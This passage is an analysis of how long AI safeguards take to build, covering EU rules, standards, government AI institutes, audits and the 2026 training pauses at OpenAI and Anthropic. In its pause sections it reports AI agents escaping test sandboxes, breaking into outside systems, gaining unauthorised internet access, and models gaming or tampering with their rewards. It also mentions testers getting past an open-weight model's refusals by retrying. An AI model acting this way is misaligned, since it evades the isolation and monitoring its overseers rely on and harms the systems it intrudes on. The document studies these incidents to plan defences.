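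### The code of practice

The EU produced its code of practice for general-purpose models much faster, in the nine months to July 2025. The code's chairs wrote the text and decided which comments to accept, so they didn't need agreement from national standards bodies. They could also write for a handful of large developers instead of every company that sells high-risk software.

Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but unlike a harmonised standard, it doesn't give them a legal presumption of compliance. They can also refuse to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025. Meta still has to obey the Act, but the Commission has to judge its compliance another way.

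The code also left a good deal to interpretation. One of its commitments requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks. More than 15 months after the code came out, this commitment still needed interpreting, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to do so. It used the commitment's wording, related law and practice in other safety-critical industries to produce a checklist for developers. Nine months was therefore enough to write a usable code, but not one that specifies exactly what a developer and an inspector should check.

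### Eight years for quantum-resistant encryption

Standards for the encryption that Mosca wanted organisations to adopt took even longer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for proposals in December 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round. It chose four methods in July 2022, published drafts of three standards in August 2023 and issued the final versions on 13 August 2024. The process took seven years and eight months, including five and a half years to choose the methods.

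NIST spent much of that time letting people attack the proposals. A method called SIKE survived more than four years of public scrutiny, and in July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for further study. Within weeks, two researchers showed how to break it in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardised SIKE in 2020, organisations could have spent years moving to encryption that attackers could break.

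A standard for testing AI safeguards also needs time for people to try to defeat it, because a test that nobody has tried to cheat may be easy to cheat. It probably doesn't need eight years, though. Encryption has to protect some secrets for decades, whereas a committee can revise an AI test every year, and would have to anyway as models change.

Most of the work still remained after NIST finished the standards. The US government set 2035, 11 years later, as its goal for moving its systems to quantum-resistant encryption. If AI developers have to rebuild their systems to meet a future standard, planners need to add that time to the time it takes to write the standard.

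### How quickly the new AI institutes became useful

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By his account, the responsible department then employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

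The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The EU's AI Office also studies models, but unlike these bodies, it enforces a law.

| | Britain | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 April 2023 | 1 November 2023 | 24 January 2024 |
| First leader, or start of operations | June 2023 | February 2024 | June 2024 |
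| First model tests | By February 2024 | By autumn 2024 | No date announced |
| First public result | Early findings in February 2024, tests of five models in May | Joint test with Britain, November 2024 | Formal information requests, August 2026 |
| Months from announcement to that result | 10 to 13 | 12 to 13 | 31 |

Britain's institute had more than 30 technical staff when it published its May 2024 results. It found that simple jailbreaks worked on all five models it tested. But it relied on developers' consent for early access to their models and had no power to delay a release.

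The American institute started with less money, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million for its first year. The institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and published its first joint test less than three months later. Its first director left in February 2025, and the new administration then changed the institute's name and priorities. Hiring people quickly does not ensure that a government will keep an institution stable long enough to build on their work.

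EU officials used the 31 months to prepare. The AI Office began with existing Commission staff, planned for 140 people and had more than 125 in 2025. It also organised the code of practice. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information 27 days later, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself. It could send the requests so soon because it had already hired staff and got to know the developers.

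National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are less prepared. Member states were supposed to name them by August 2025. In October 2026 a legal consultant said countries were still setting them up, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

### Older security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied cases that show some of the delays between writing a rule and enforcing it. They didn't measure how long each regime took to improve security, and they found too little public data to say which approach worked best.

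A blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States, and the electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies didn't fully follow. Congress allowed enforcement only in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. For most of those forty years Congress wasn't trying to make the standards binding, so the gap is a poor estimate of how long the work had to take. The voluntary period still had some value, because the industry body already had standards and experience when it got the power to punish violations.

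In health care, a 1996 law led to rules on protecting patients' records. Regulators at first relied on organisations to assess themselves. When they began to audit a sample, they found that many of those organisations lacked basic safeguards. The regulator covers more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, or about one investigator for every 17,000 organisations.

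Defence contractors were also allowed to assess their own security. Auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that some lacked protections as basic as multifactor authentication. The department did not issue its final rule requiring many contractors to hire outside assessors until October 2024. A planner who accepts self-assessment as a temporary measure should expect it to last longer than intended.

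The government set 18 security goals for chemical plants and let each site choose how to meet them. A review found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and the law behind the programme expired in 2023. The standards still existed, but nobody could enforce them, so they no longer met the definition of "in place" used for AI safeguards.

Nuclear plant operators need a licence, so if the regulator is slow, the plant usually has to wait. Most AI rules have no such requirement. Under the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, for example, developers can release a model without a regulator's approval, so the public bears more of the risk if inspectors arrive late. The nuclear regulator also uses incident reports to decide where to send its inspectors, and an AI agency with few staff could do the same.

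### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

The Illinois audit duty covers few companies, which makes the problem easier than in health care. Suppose ten developers each need eight auditors for three months:

10 developers × 8 auditors × 3 months = 240 person-months, or 20 person-years

Twenty full-time auditors could do this if the audits were spread evenly over a year. If every developer wanted its audit in the same three months, the work would take 80 auditors. These numbers are invented, but it would be possible to find even several times as many people by 2028.

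Finding the right people will be harder. One team may have to judge tests of biological knowledge, the security of model weights and the way a company makes decisions. Few people can do any of these well, and AI companies can pay them more than auditors can. The Illinois ban on auditors with a financial stake also rules out many people who recently left AI companies and still own shares. The White House accord and the EU code will increase demand for the same specialists, as would a federal audit law.

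Someone also has to check the auditors. Shops that take card payments must follow the payment industry's security standards, and other companies scan the shops' networks to verify compliance. Mitch and colleagues cite tests in which some of these companies missed known flaws and so sometimes certified businesses with serious weaknesses. An AI auditor could make the same mistake without anyone noticing for years, because a catastrophic failure may be rare even at a badly run developer.

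There will probably be enough auditors to sign reports for Illinois in 2028, but too few to test every important claim in depth. Each developer writes its own safety plan, so without a common technical standard, an auditor can check whether the developer kept its promises but has less basis for judging whether it promised enough. A state that wants more from the first audits would need to start agreeing on test methods and trying them on real developers in 2027.

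### The case for building capacity before anyone is sure

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how strictly to do it. They assume that AI could transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows when the transformation will come or how best to govern AI. They also assume that AI will eventually need some governance, because it affects national security, and that competent institutions take a long time to build. If they are right, a government that waits for certainty before building these institutions may not have them in time.

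They reject leaving the matter to the market, because companies don't bear all the losses from a disaster. They also reject strict rules now, because lawmakers don't yet know what to regulate. They propose that governments collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, build teams to test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Taxpayers, rather than AI companies, would bear most of the cost.

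Preparing early can be sensible even if the capacity is probably never needed. Suppose a testing agency costs $50 million a year, and there is a 20% chance that the country will urgently need it after three years. The three years of preparation cost $150 million, which is worth spending on average if having the agency ready, instead of late, would prevent at least $750 million of harm ($150 million ÷ 0.2).

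The calculation supports building something early, but it doesn't justify every proposal. Winter and Bullock go too far when they claim that almost any measure that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. Governments have few people who understand frontier AI, so putting them on a weak project takes them away from a better one. An agency with broad powers could also misuse those powers or protect the companies it works with.

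One objection is that governments can move quickly when they want to. Britain went from having one specialist to publishing findings in about eight months. If an agency takes less than a year to set up, a government could wait for clearer evidence and save money.

This is a good argument about hiring, and it weakens Winter and Bullock's last assumption. Britain found capable staff far faster than the history of health or chemical regulation would suggest. But it started early, was well funded and had only a few dozen posts to fill. A government that starts in the middle of a crisis may have to compete with other governments and AI companies for the same people. Hiring experts also would not give it powers of compulsion, which the British institute still lacked after its first year.

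## How far urgency and AI labour shorten the wait

Money and urgency sped up hiring for Britain's taskforce but did not give it legal powers. Most safeguards include some steps that people can speed up and some that they can't, so the time a determined company or government can save depends on the mix.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their training and testing to strengthen their safeguards. They added monitoring and isolation within weeks, although OpenAI had to stop again 23 days after it restarted its largest training run. AI labour can also speed up this kind of software work. Neither urgency nor AI labour does much to shorten the time it takes to construct a building, complete a background check or reach an agreement among governments, and faster AI development may also mean that safeguards are needed sooner.

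### Fixed waiting and compressible work

A planner can split a lead time into two parts:

T = S + W/k

T is the lead time, S is waiting time that extra effort can't shorten, W is work time that it can, and k is how many times faster the work goes. S and W include only steps on the critical path.

In an invented example, a misuse classifier needs half a month of fixed waiting and 2.5 months of work, for a total of three months. A secure facility needs 30 months of fixed waiting and 6 months of work, for a total of 36. If the work goes five times faster, the classifier takes 0.5 + 2.5/5 = 1 month, and the facility takes 30 + 6/5 = 31.2 months.

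| Speed-up of the work (k) | Classifier | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 36 months |
| 2 | 1.75 months | 33 months |
| 5 | 1 month | 31.2 months |
| 20 | 0.6 months | 30.3 months |
| Unlimited | 0.5 months | 30 months |

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Even with infinitely fast workers, the facility would take 30 months. Faster work helps the classifier much more at first, but going from five to 20 times faster saves only about 11 more days.

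Money may shorten some waits that extra labour can't. More engineers won't make an electrical transformer arrive sooner, but money might, if another buyer will sell its place in the queue. Software projects have fixed waits too. Anthropic ran its final classifier on real traffic for a month before relying on it, and faster programming would not have made customers send those requests any sooner.

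### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one.

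Anthropic then checked its own records and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that an outside company had set up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes it made over the following month and an earlier freeze in April.

Much of what the two companies halted was reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated workspaces, called environments, and gets rewards for success.

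| Company and start | What it halted | Safeguards it added | How long | Still on hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL environments | A common specification and a new review process | About a month | Faulty environments, until repaired |
| OpenAI, after the July incident | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run | Some smaller experimental runs on 1 September |
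| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Cyber tests of unreleased models and higher-risk RL environments | Real-time blocking of escape attempts and stronger isolation | Several weeks for the RL environments | Some high-risk environments on 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | A bar on internet access and repairs to newly found flaws | 11 days | Internet access |

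OpenAI needed more than monitoring in place before it could restart its largest run. On 7 August the company concluded that a new model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems without human help, which is the highest cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. It restarted the run three weeks later, once it had met new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

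These periods probably understate the lead time for a company with less to build on. Like the 87 days before ASL-3, the pauses mostly cover the last stage of longer projects. OpenAI was already monitoring its riskiest training runs and extended that system to other runs. Anthropic had been building classifiers for years and adapted the classifier from its tests for use in training.

Moving this fast also had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched, and acknowledged that the stricter security had caused costly delays to its research. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety, but neither of OpenAI's own accounts states how many people were involved.

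Anthropic gave a staffing figure for work that began before the July incidents. In early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated onto safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers had stayed for two and a half months, they would have supplied about 31 person-years of labour.

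In roughly three months, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, blocked outgoing traffic by default and retired old systems. Some of this overlaps with the urgent work that RAND thought would take about a year. The comparison overstates how much time urgency saves, though, because Anthropic had activated ASL-3 security almost a year earlier and so did not start from RAND's baseline.

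The engineers could only speed up work that someone had put on their list. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where its July incidents happened. More staff would have finished the listed work sooner but still missed the evaluations.

### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI had designed its August network controls so that one compromised program or service would not be enough to give an agent unauthorised internet access. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Either OpenAI had not yet applied the new controls to that environment, or the controls did not cover this kind of error, so the safeguards it had installed did not yet protect against this threat.

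The hurried work may still have helped. OpenAI reported that it contained the breach, and a company with no monitoring might not have noticed it. But isolation has to hold in every environment where a capable model runs, and checking them all takes longer than designing the isolation rule.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. Before then, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. These flaws are further evidence that the August work was incomplete.

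One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They released no new version at the time, so users still had the error more than six months later. Faster programming would not have helped, because the slow step was getting the correction to users.

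On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every one that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches. The second pause has therefore ended without public proof that the repairs are sufficient. Barring internet access may be its most dependable measure because it is quick and easy to understand, though it is blunt and makes some research harder.

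Anthropic's most recent delay allows more time for safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei announcing that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company aims to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to this work and was moving well over 100. The company may extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January, which is safer than restarting on a fixed date.

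All these durations come from the companies themselves. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It also notes that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, disclosed a delay of more than a month. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was spent on safeguards and how much would have happened anyway.

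### Where AI labour helps

In 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, used AI to help port it to another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. A port suits AI well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the programmer can compare the two. Moving training jobs to better-isolated systems or replacing an outside supplier's software is similar work. Looking for security flaws that ordinary tests miss would still take time.

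Anthropic has also developed automated alignment researchers, AI agents that run experiments on how to make models behave as intended. Their work resembles improving a classifier against a measurable score, such as the share of known attacks it blocks. But an agent may raise the score without improving the safeguard. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos because the model was learning to game its rewards, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to appear honest.

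Using AI agents to attack safeguards may save the most time. People spent two months attacking Anthropic's first classifier, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws within an 11-day pause. Many agents can work at once, around the clock. However, agents from one company may miss the same flaws, so a developer still needs outsiders to attack the system and confirm the repairs.

People can also become the bottleneck when AI or other automation increases output. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers sometimes dismissed a real fault as a false alarm. The company eventually froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

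Suppose a safeguard takes two months to write and one month to review. If AI writes it five times faster, the total falls from three months to 1.4. If the reviewers then need twice as long because they don't know the code, the total rises to 2.4 months, which cancels most of the time saved.

A developer could skip the review, but faulty environments might then reach training. To test what can happen when they do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating or were vulnerable to it. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

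The best evidence on the overall speed-up comes from AI development rather than safeguards. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

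If k were 12 and the whole process went only 1.9 times faster, then by the formula, fixed waiting would make up about 48% of the original time. AI labour could then never make progress more than about 2.1 times as fast as before. But METR saw no major bottleneck ahead, so a likelier explanation is that the staff overestimated their gains. The two figures also have different baselines, because staff already used AI before October 2025. These are reasons for planners to be cautious about using an employee's reported speed-up as k.

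Even the 1.9 estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear answers, unlike many security decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment.

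### Buildings, background checks and agreement

AI could help design an SL5 site, find mistakes in the plans and schedule the builders. But the developer would still have to build shielded walls and wait for transformers and the next generation of chips. The developer is meant to activate SL5 within six months, on the assumption that this waiting is already over.

AI could do some of the work in a background check, such as comparing a candidate's forms with public records. Much of the rest is waiting for agencies to reply and former colleagues to agree to an interview. An employer can hire more investigators to shorten its queue, but it can't make an outside agency reply. Rushing is also risky, because an investigator who skips an interview may miss the one person who knows about a problem.

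The time needed to reach agreement is harder to divide into S and W, because writing and bargaining happen together. The AI Act's first standard was in preparation for 29 months before its public enquiry. If a third of that time was spent on writing, and AI could have done the writing five times faster, the whole process would have taken about 33 months instead of 41. If only a tenth was spent on writing, it would still have taken between 38 and 39 months, because the committee would have needed the rest of the time to settle its disagreements.

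Urgency shortens the political part of the wait more than AI does, because frightened politicians may drop objections they would otherwise have defended for years. The White House accord took only 17 days, though it has no legal force. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly, but he has still argued for starting with transparency laws and adding stricter ones as evidence accumulates. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this sequence is too slow if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimates.

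The objection's arithmetic is right. Illinois alone took five months to pass its law, and audits will not begin for nearly 18 months after that. A second, stricter law that waited for the first audits would start even later. Legislators could save that time by drafting it while the first law takes effect, without having to draft any faster.

### Faster AI also moves the deadline

AI that speeds up work on safeguards can also speed up work on the models that make them necessary. Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months away, and AI then doubles the pace of development, so that it arrives in 12. At the same time, AI makes the compressible work on safeguards five times faster. The two projects from the earlier example would fare as follows:

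| | Months until needed | Lead time in months | Spare time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, before | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Classifier, after | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Secure facility, before | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| Secure facility, after | 12 | 31.2 | −19.2 |

Both projects have less spare time, even though work on the safeguards sped up more than work on the models. The classifier is still comfortable, but the facility goes from a year late to more than a year and a half late. Spare time grows only if

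W × (1 − 1/k) > D × (1 − 1/a)

where D is the original time until the date of need and a is the speed-up in AI development. The left side is the time saved on the safeguard, and the right side is the time lost from the deadline. With these numbers, a project needs more than 15 months of compressible work to come out ahead, and few safeguards have that much on their critical path.

The number of times a developer can repeat a project matters as well as the months to spare. A developer could complete eight consecutive rounds of the classifier project in the original 24 months, and 12 in the shortened 12 months. If the main problem is answering new jailbreaks, faster AI may leave the developer better off, provided that AI doesn't help attackers find them even faster. The developer of the secure facility doesn't get this benefit because it can't finish even one facility in the time available.

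How well the example fits depends on why AI is improving faster. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Exame reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credits his company's progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and less to automation. He also thinks AI could help improve the first stage of training as early as 2027, and that models might then advance faster than the methods for overseeing them. If he is right about 2026, the deadline can come sooner without safeguard work speeding up as much.

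A company can choose to use AI on safeguards first. Anthropic is trying a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a more capable model before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Its alignment and security teams can use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use. According to Business Today, Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and some of that work could also make models more capable, since a team could use a better test for dangerous abilities to increase them.

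Many classifier repairs can be done in 14 days, and a company with experience could build a new classifier in 90. If a facility requires 30 months of waiting that can't be shortened and six months of work that can, a 90-day head start with a better model would save at most part of those six months.

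## Which safeguards must start first

AI labour and larger teams take only a few months off a three-year project, so a planner with a fixed deadline has to start the slow safeguards years before the fast ones. If a dangerous model arrives in early 2028, it is already too late to start three years of security work or a law on the EU's timetable, but a misuse classifier can wait until late 2027. The order also depends on how soon people need each safeguard and which safeguards don't work without another.

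| Safeguard | Lead time | Evidence | What makes it slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of a working classifier | Days for most jailbreaks, months for a new design | Developer's target, supported by experiments | Learning that a jailbreak exists |
| New misuse classifier | At most 87 days for the last stage, or 287 days from the first bounty | One recorded case | Testing by attackers, reducing false alarms |
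| Security against criminals | About a year for the urgent work, 20 months for ASL-3 | Expert estimate, one recorded case | Changing how a whole company works |
| Security against top states (SL5) | 2 to 5 years | Estimates and targets | Buildings, chips and vetted staff |
| Government testing institute | 10 to 13 months to first results | Two recorded cases | Hiring specialists |
| US state law | 11 to 22 months to entry into force | Three recorded cases | Waiting between signature and duties |
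| EU AI Act | 39 months to entry into force, 63 to enforceable rules for general-purpose models | One recorded case | Negotiation, then staged duties |
| Harmonised standard | 41 months from request to legal effect | One recorded case | Agreeing on a draft |

Several of these figures are targets or come from a single case, but the differences are large enough to remain even if the figures are far off. Even if a developer needs all 287 days for a classifier and only two years for SL5, SL5 still takes about two and a half times as long.

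### A calendar for March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is a weak forecast, but the event is worth planning for. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) call the arrival of AI agents with strong research skills a "natural deadline" for safety, security and governance measures. They warn that AI might then improve faster than developers can test new protections or governments can notice new threats.

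Suppose every safeguard has to be in place by 31 March 2028. The table gives the latest start date for four of them and the result of starting all four on 1 January 2027.

| Safeguard | Lead time | Latest start | Ready if begun on 1 January 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | 3 months | 31 December 2027 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months early |
| Security against criminals | 12 months | 31 March 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 3 months early |
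| SL5 programme | 36 months | 31 March 2025 | 1 January 2030 | 21 months late |
| Law on the AI Act's timetable | 39 months | 31 December 2024 | 1 April 2030 | 24 months late |

The December 2027 date for the classifier assumes no mistakes. A developer that has never built one would plan on 287 days and would have to start by 18 June 2027.

The SL5 task force began work in March 2025, exactly on time by this calendar, but so far it has produced a draft standard and no site. The comparable data centre in Utah took more than three years just to build, so a delay of 21 months may be an underestimate.

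The last row counts only the time until a law enters into force. If we count until rules on general-purpose models can be enforced, the latest start date was 31 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortunately, the EU can already enforce its rules, and Illinois's hardest duties start three months before the deadline. The row matters for powers that no law yet provides, such as a US official's power to suspend dangerous work. Illinois's law takes 23 months from the filing of the bill to the start of its hardest duties. At that pace, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2027 would take full effect in December 2028, eight months after the deadline.

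Safeguard work is still worthwhile after a missed start date, because each further month of delay pushes the finish back by a month and lengthens the time without protection. The dangerous model may also arrive later than March 2028. Suppose a planner sees a 40% chance that it arrives before 2030, 25% that it arrives in 2030 or 2031, and 35% that it arrives later or never. An SL5 site begun in January 2027 would then have a 60% chance of being ready in time, compared with 35% if work began two years later.

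### The argument and its premises

The case for starting the slowest safeguards first has four premises:

1. Lead times differ widely.
2. Extra effort can't shorten the slow ones enough.
3. People will need the slow ones.
4. Starting early costs less than being late.

The recorded durations support the first premise. However, Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which would make most of them late for March 2028. They give no durations for individual practices. They recommend, among other things, that developers be able to detect AI agents that misuse large amounts of computing power. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more training runs within weeks in 2026, but it was building on an existing system, so two years may be right for a company that starts from nothing. Still, a planner who allows two years for every safeguard will start work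 on classifiers too early and on SL5 too late.

The second premise holds for buildings, chips and background checks. It is less certain for laws, since a disaster could frighten legislators into acting within weeks. But such a law would come too late to prevent the disaster that prompted it, and enforcing it would still require inspectors.

The third premise is a forecast and could be wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend their strictest security for when AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year. The agents would need help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. They acknowledge that AI may never reach this point. Theft of model weights is less speculative. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak by 2024, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its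 time. These leaks are evidence that developers lose control of weights, but not that this leads to catastrophe.

A planner can start a slow project without being certain it will be needed, because starting doesn't require committing to all of it. Suppose an SL5 site would cost $20 billion, but the first year of studies, design and talks with suppliers would cost $200 million. A developer that starts now risks 1% of the total to finish a year earlier. If the danger looks less likely after that year, it can stop.

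This supports the fourth premise for the cheap early stages of a project. The support is weaker for a full-scale site, where the developer might spend billions on protection that it never uses. It is weaker still for a strict law, which imposes costs from the first day on everyone it covers.

### When the fast safeguard comes first

Planners should rank safeguards by latest start date, not by lead time. Starting with the slowest safeguard is right only if people need all of them on the same day. Suppose a developer will release a model with dangerous cyber abilities on 1 April 2027 and expects to need SL5 by 31 December 2030. Work on a filter that takes three months to put in place has to start by 1 January 2027, while a three-year SL5 programme can wait until 31 December 2027.

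Clymer and colleagues set different deadlines for the safeguards they recommend. They want monitoring of internal AI agents in place by the time agents automate most research and engineering at a company, which they judge by whether losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers. The strictest security can wait until AI is improving rapidly towards catastrophic abilities, which is a later and less certain point. A company could therefore reasonably finish its monitoring first, even if both jobs took equally long.

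In many cases a developer can start quick and slow safeguards at the same time, because different people train classifiers, construct buildings and make chips. The projects compete mainly for security engineers and for managers' attention, and this can lead a developer to do them in the wrong order. Every new model and every new jailbreak creates work due within weeks. A team that always works on the nearest deadline may not reach a three-year project until after the date it needed to start. A developer can avoid this by giving the slow project its own staff and budget.

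### Early designs can be wrong

An early start also risks putting the wrong safeguards in place. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Winter and Bullock describe the same choice for AI, in which a government that acts too early may stifle useful work or lock in bad rules, and one that acts too late may no longer be able to govern effectively.

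Early AI safeguards have already needed correction. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test its models every three months, according to the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026). About a year later, the company changed the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The 2023 policy also required a safety margin based on how a model would perform with six times more scaling, but the company found that its methods couldn't predict this with confidence. If a legislature had written either rule into law in 2023, developers might still be following it.

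A company can correct such mistakes quickly. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, about one every four and a half months. The EU needed about eight months just to postpone some of the AI Act's dates.

The AI Act supports both sides of the dilemma. If legislators had passed the 2021 proposal quickly, the law would have had no rules on general-purpose models. But starting early still helped, even though the early design was wrong, because legislators could add those rules to a bill already under way.

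The dilemma is milder than it looks for security. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would disrupt the developer's work. For example, some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. Restricting access mostly means changing permissions and software, so a developer can settle much of that disagreement later. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run basic systems that let a security team see and control what happens on its network, so a developer is unlikely to regret building these first.

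Chip features are a harder case because developers must either accept some risk of a wrong design or miss a chip generation. Laws can avoid much of this problem if they let officials update the technical definitions, as Winter and Bullock propose.

### Safeguards that depend on one another

A classifier protects a model only while the model stays on the developer's servers, so when protection begins depends on the attacker. If all the work began on 1 January 2027, a customer with harmful requests would face a tested classifier from April 2027. A criminal gang could still try to avoid the classifier by stealing the weights, and most of the security against such a gang would not be in place until January 2028. Security against the most capable states would take until January 2030. A developer that announced in April 2027 that its model was safe from misuse would therefore be right only about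 misuse by customers.

Security measures depend on each other in the same way. RAND warns that extra spending on defenses against one kind of attack, such as hacking, doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another, such as physical access or bribery. A thief can also bypass a well-secured system if the developer keeps a less secure copy of the weights elsewhere.

Security may depend on law too. Nevo doubts that companies will pay for SL5 without government help, and Thiergart and colleagues think that adequate checks on staff might require new legal powers. If a developer had to wait 39 months for a law to provide the money before starting 36 months of building, the whole process would take 75 months, and someone would have had to propose the law by the end of 2021.

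The wait is shorter if only the background checks need the law, because the builders can work before it takes effect. The law and then eight months of checks would take 47 months, which is still longer than the 36 months of building, so the finish date would depend on the law. If legislators matched Illinois's 11 months to entry into force, the law and the checks would take 19 months, and the finish date would again depend on the building. A planner who doesn't know whether SL5 needs a statute should find out early, because the answer could change the finish date by years.

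Developers can do some of this without a new law. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better.

Governments also need information before they can use their powers. Clymer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the British and American institutes tested models only before their release to outsiders and could not track models that a company used internally, which might include an automated AI researcher. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for risk assessments that cover models in internal use. A duty to report on these models is simpler than a duty to secure them against a state, so legislators could pass it first and use the reports to decide what else they need.

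### Open-weight models set a second deadline

So far the date of need has depended on when the first developer builds a dangerous model. A second deadline comes when others publish an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. As the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, developers of such models can't ban users or make everyone use a classifier, and users can often remove refusal training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again.

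The second deadline is therefore

date of spread = date of the first dangerous model + lag of open-weight models

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

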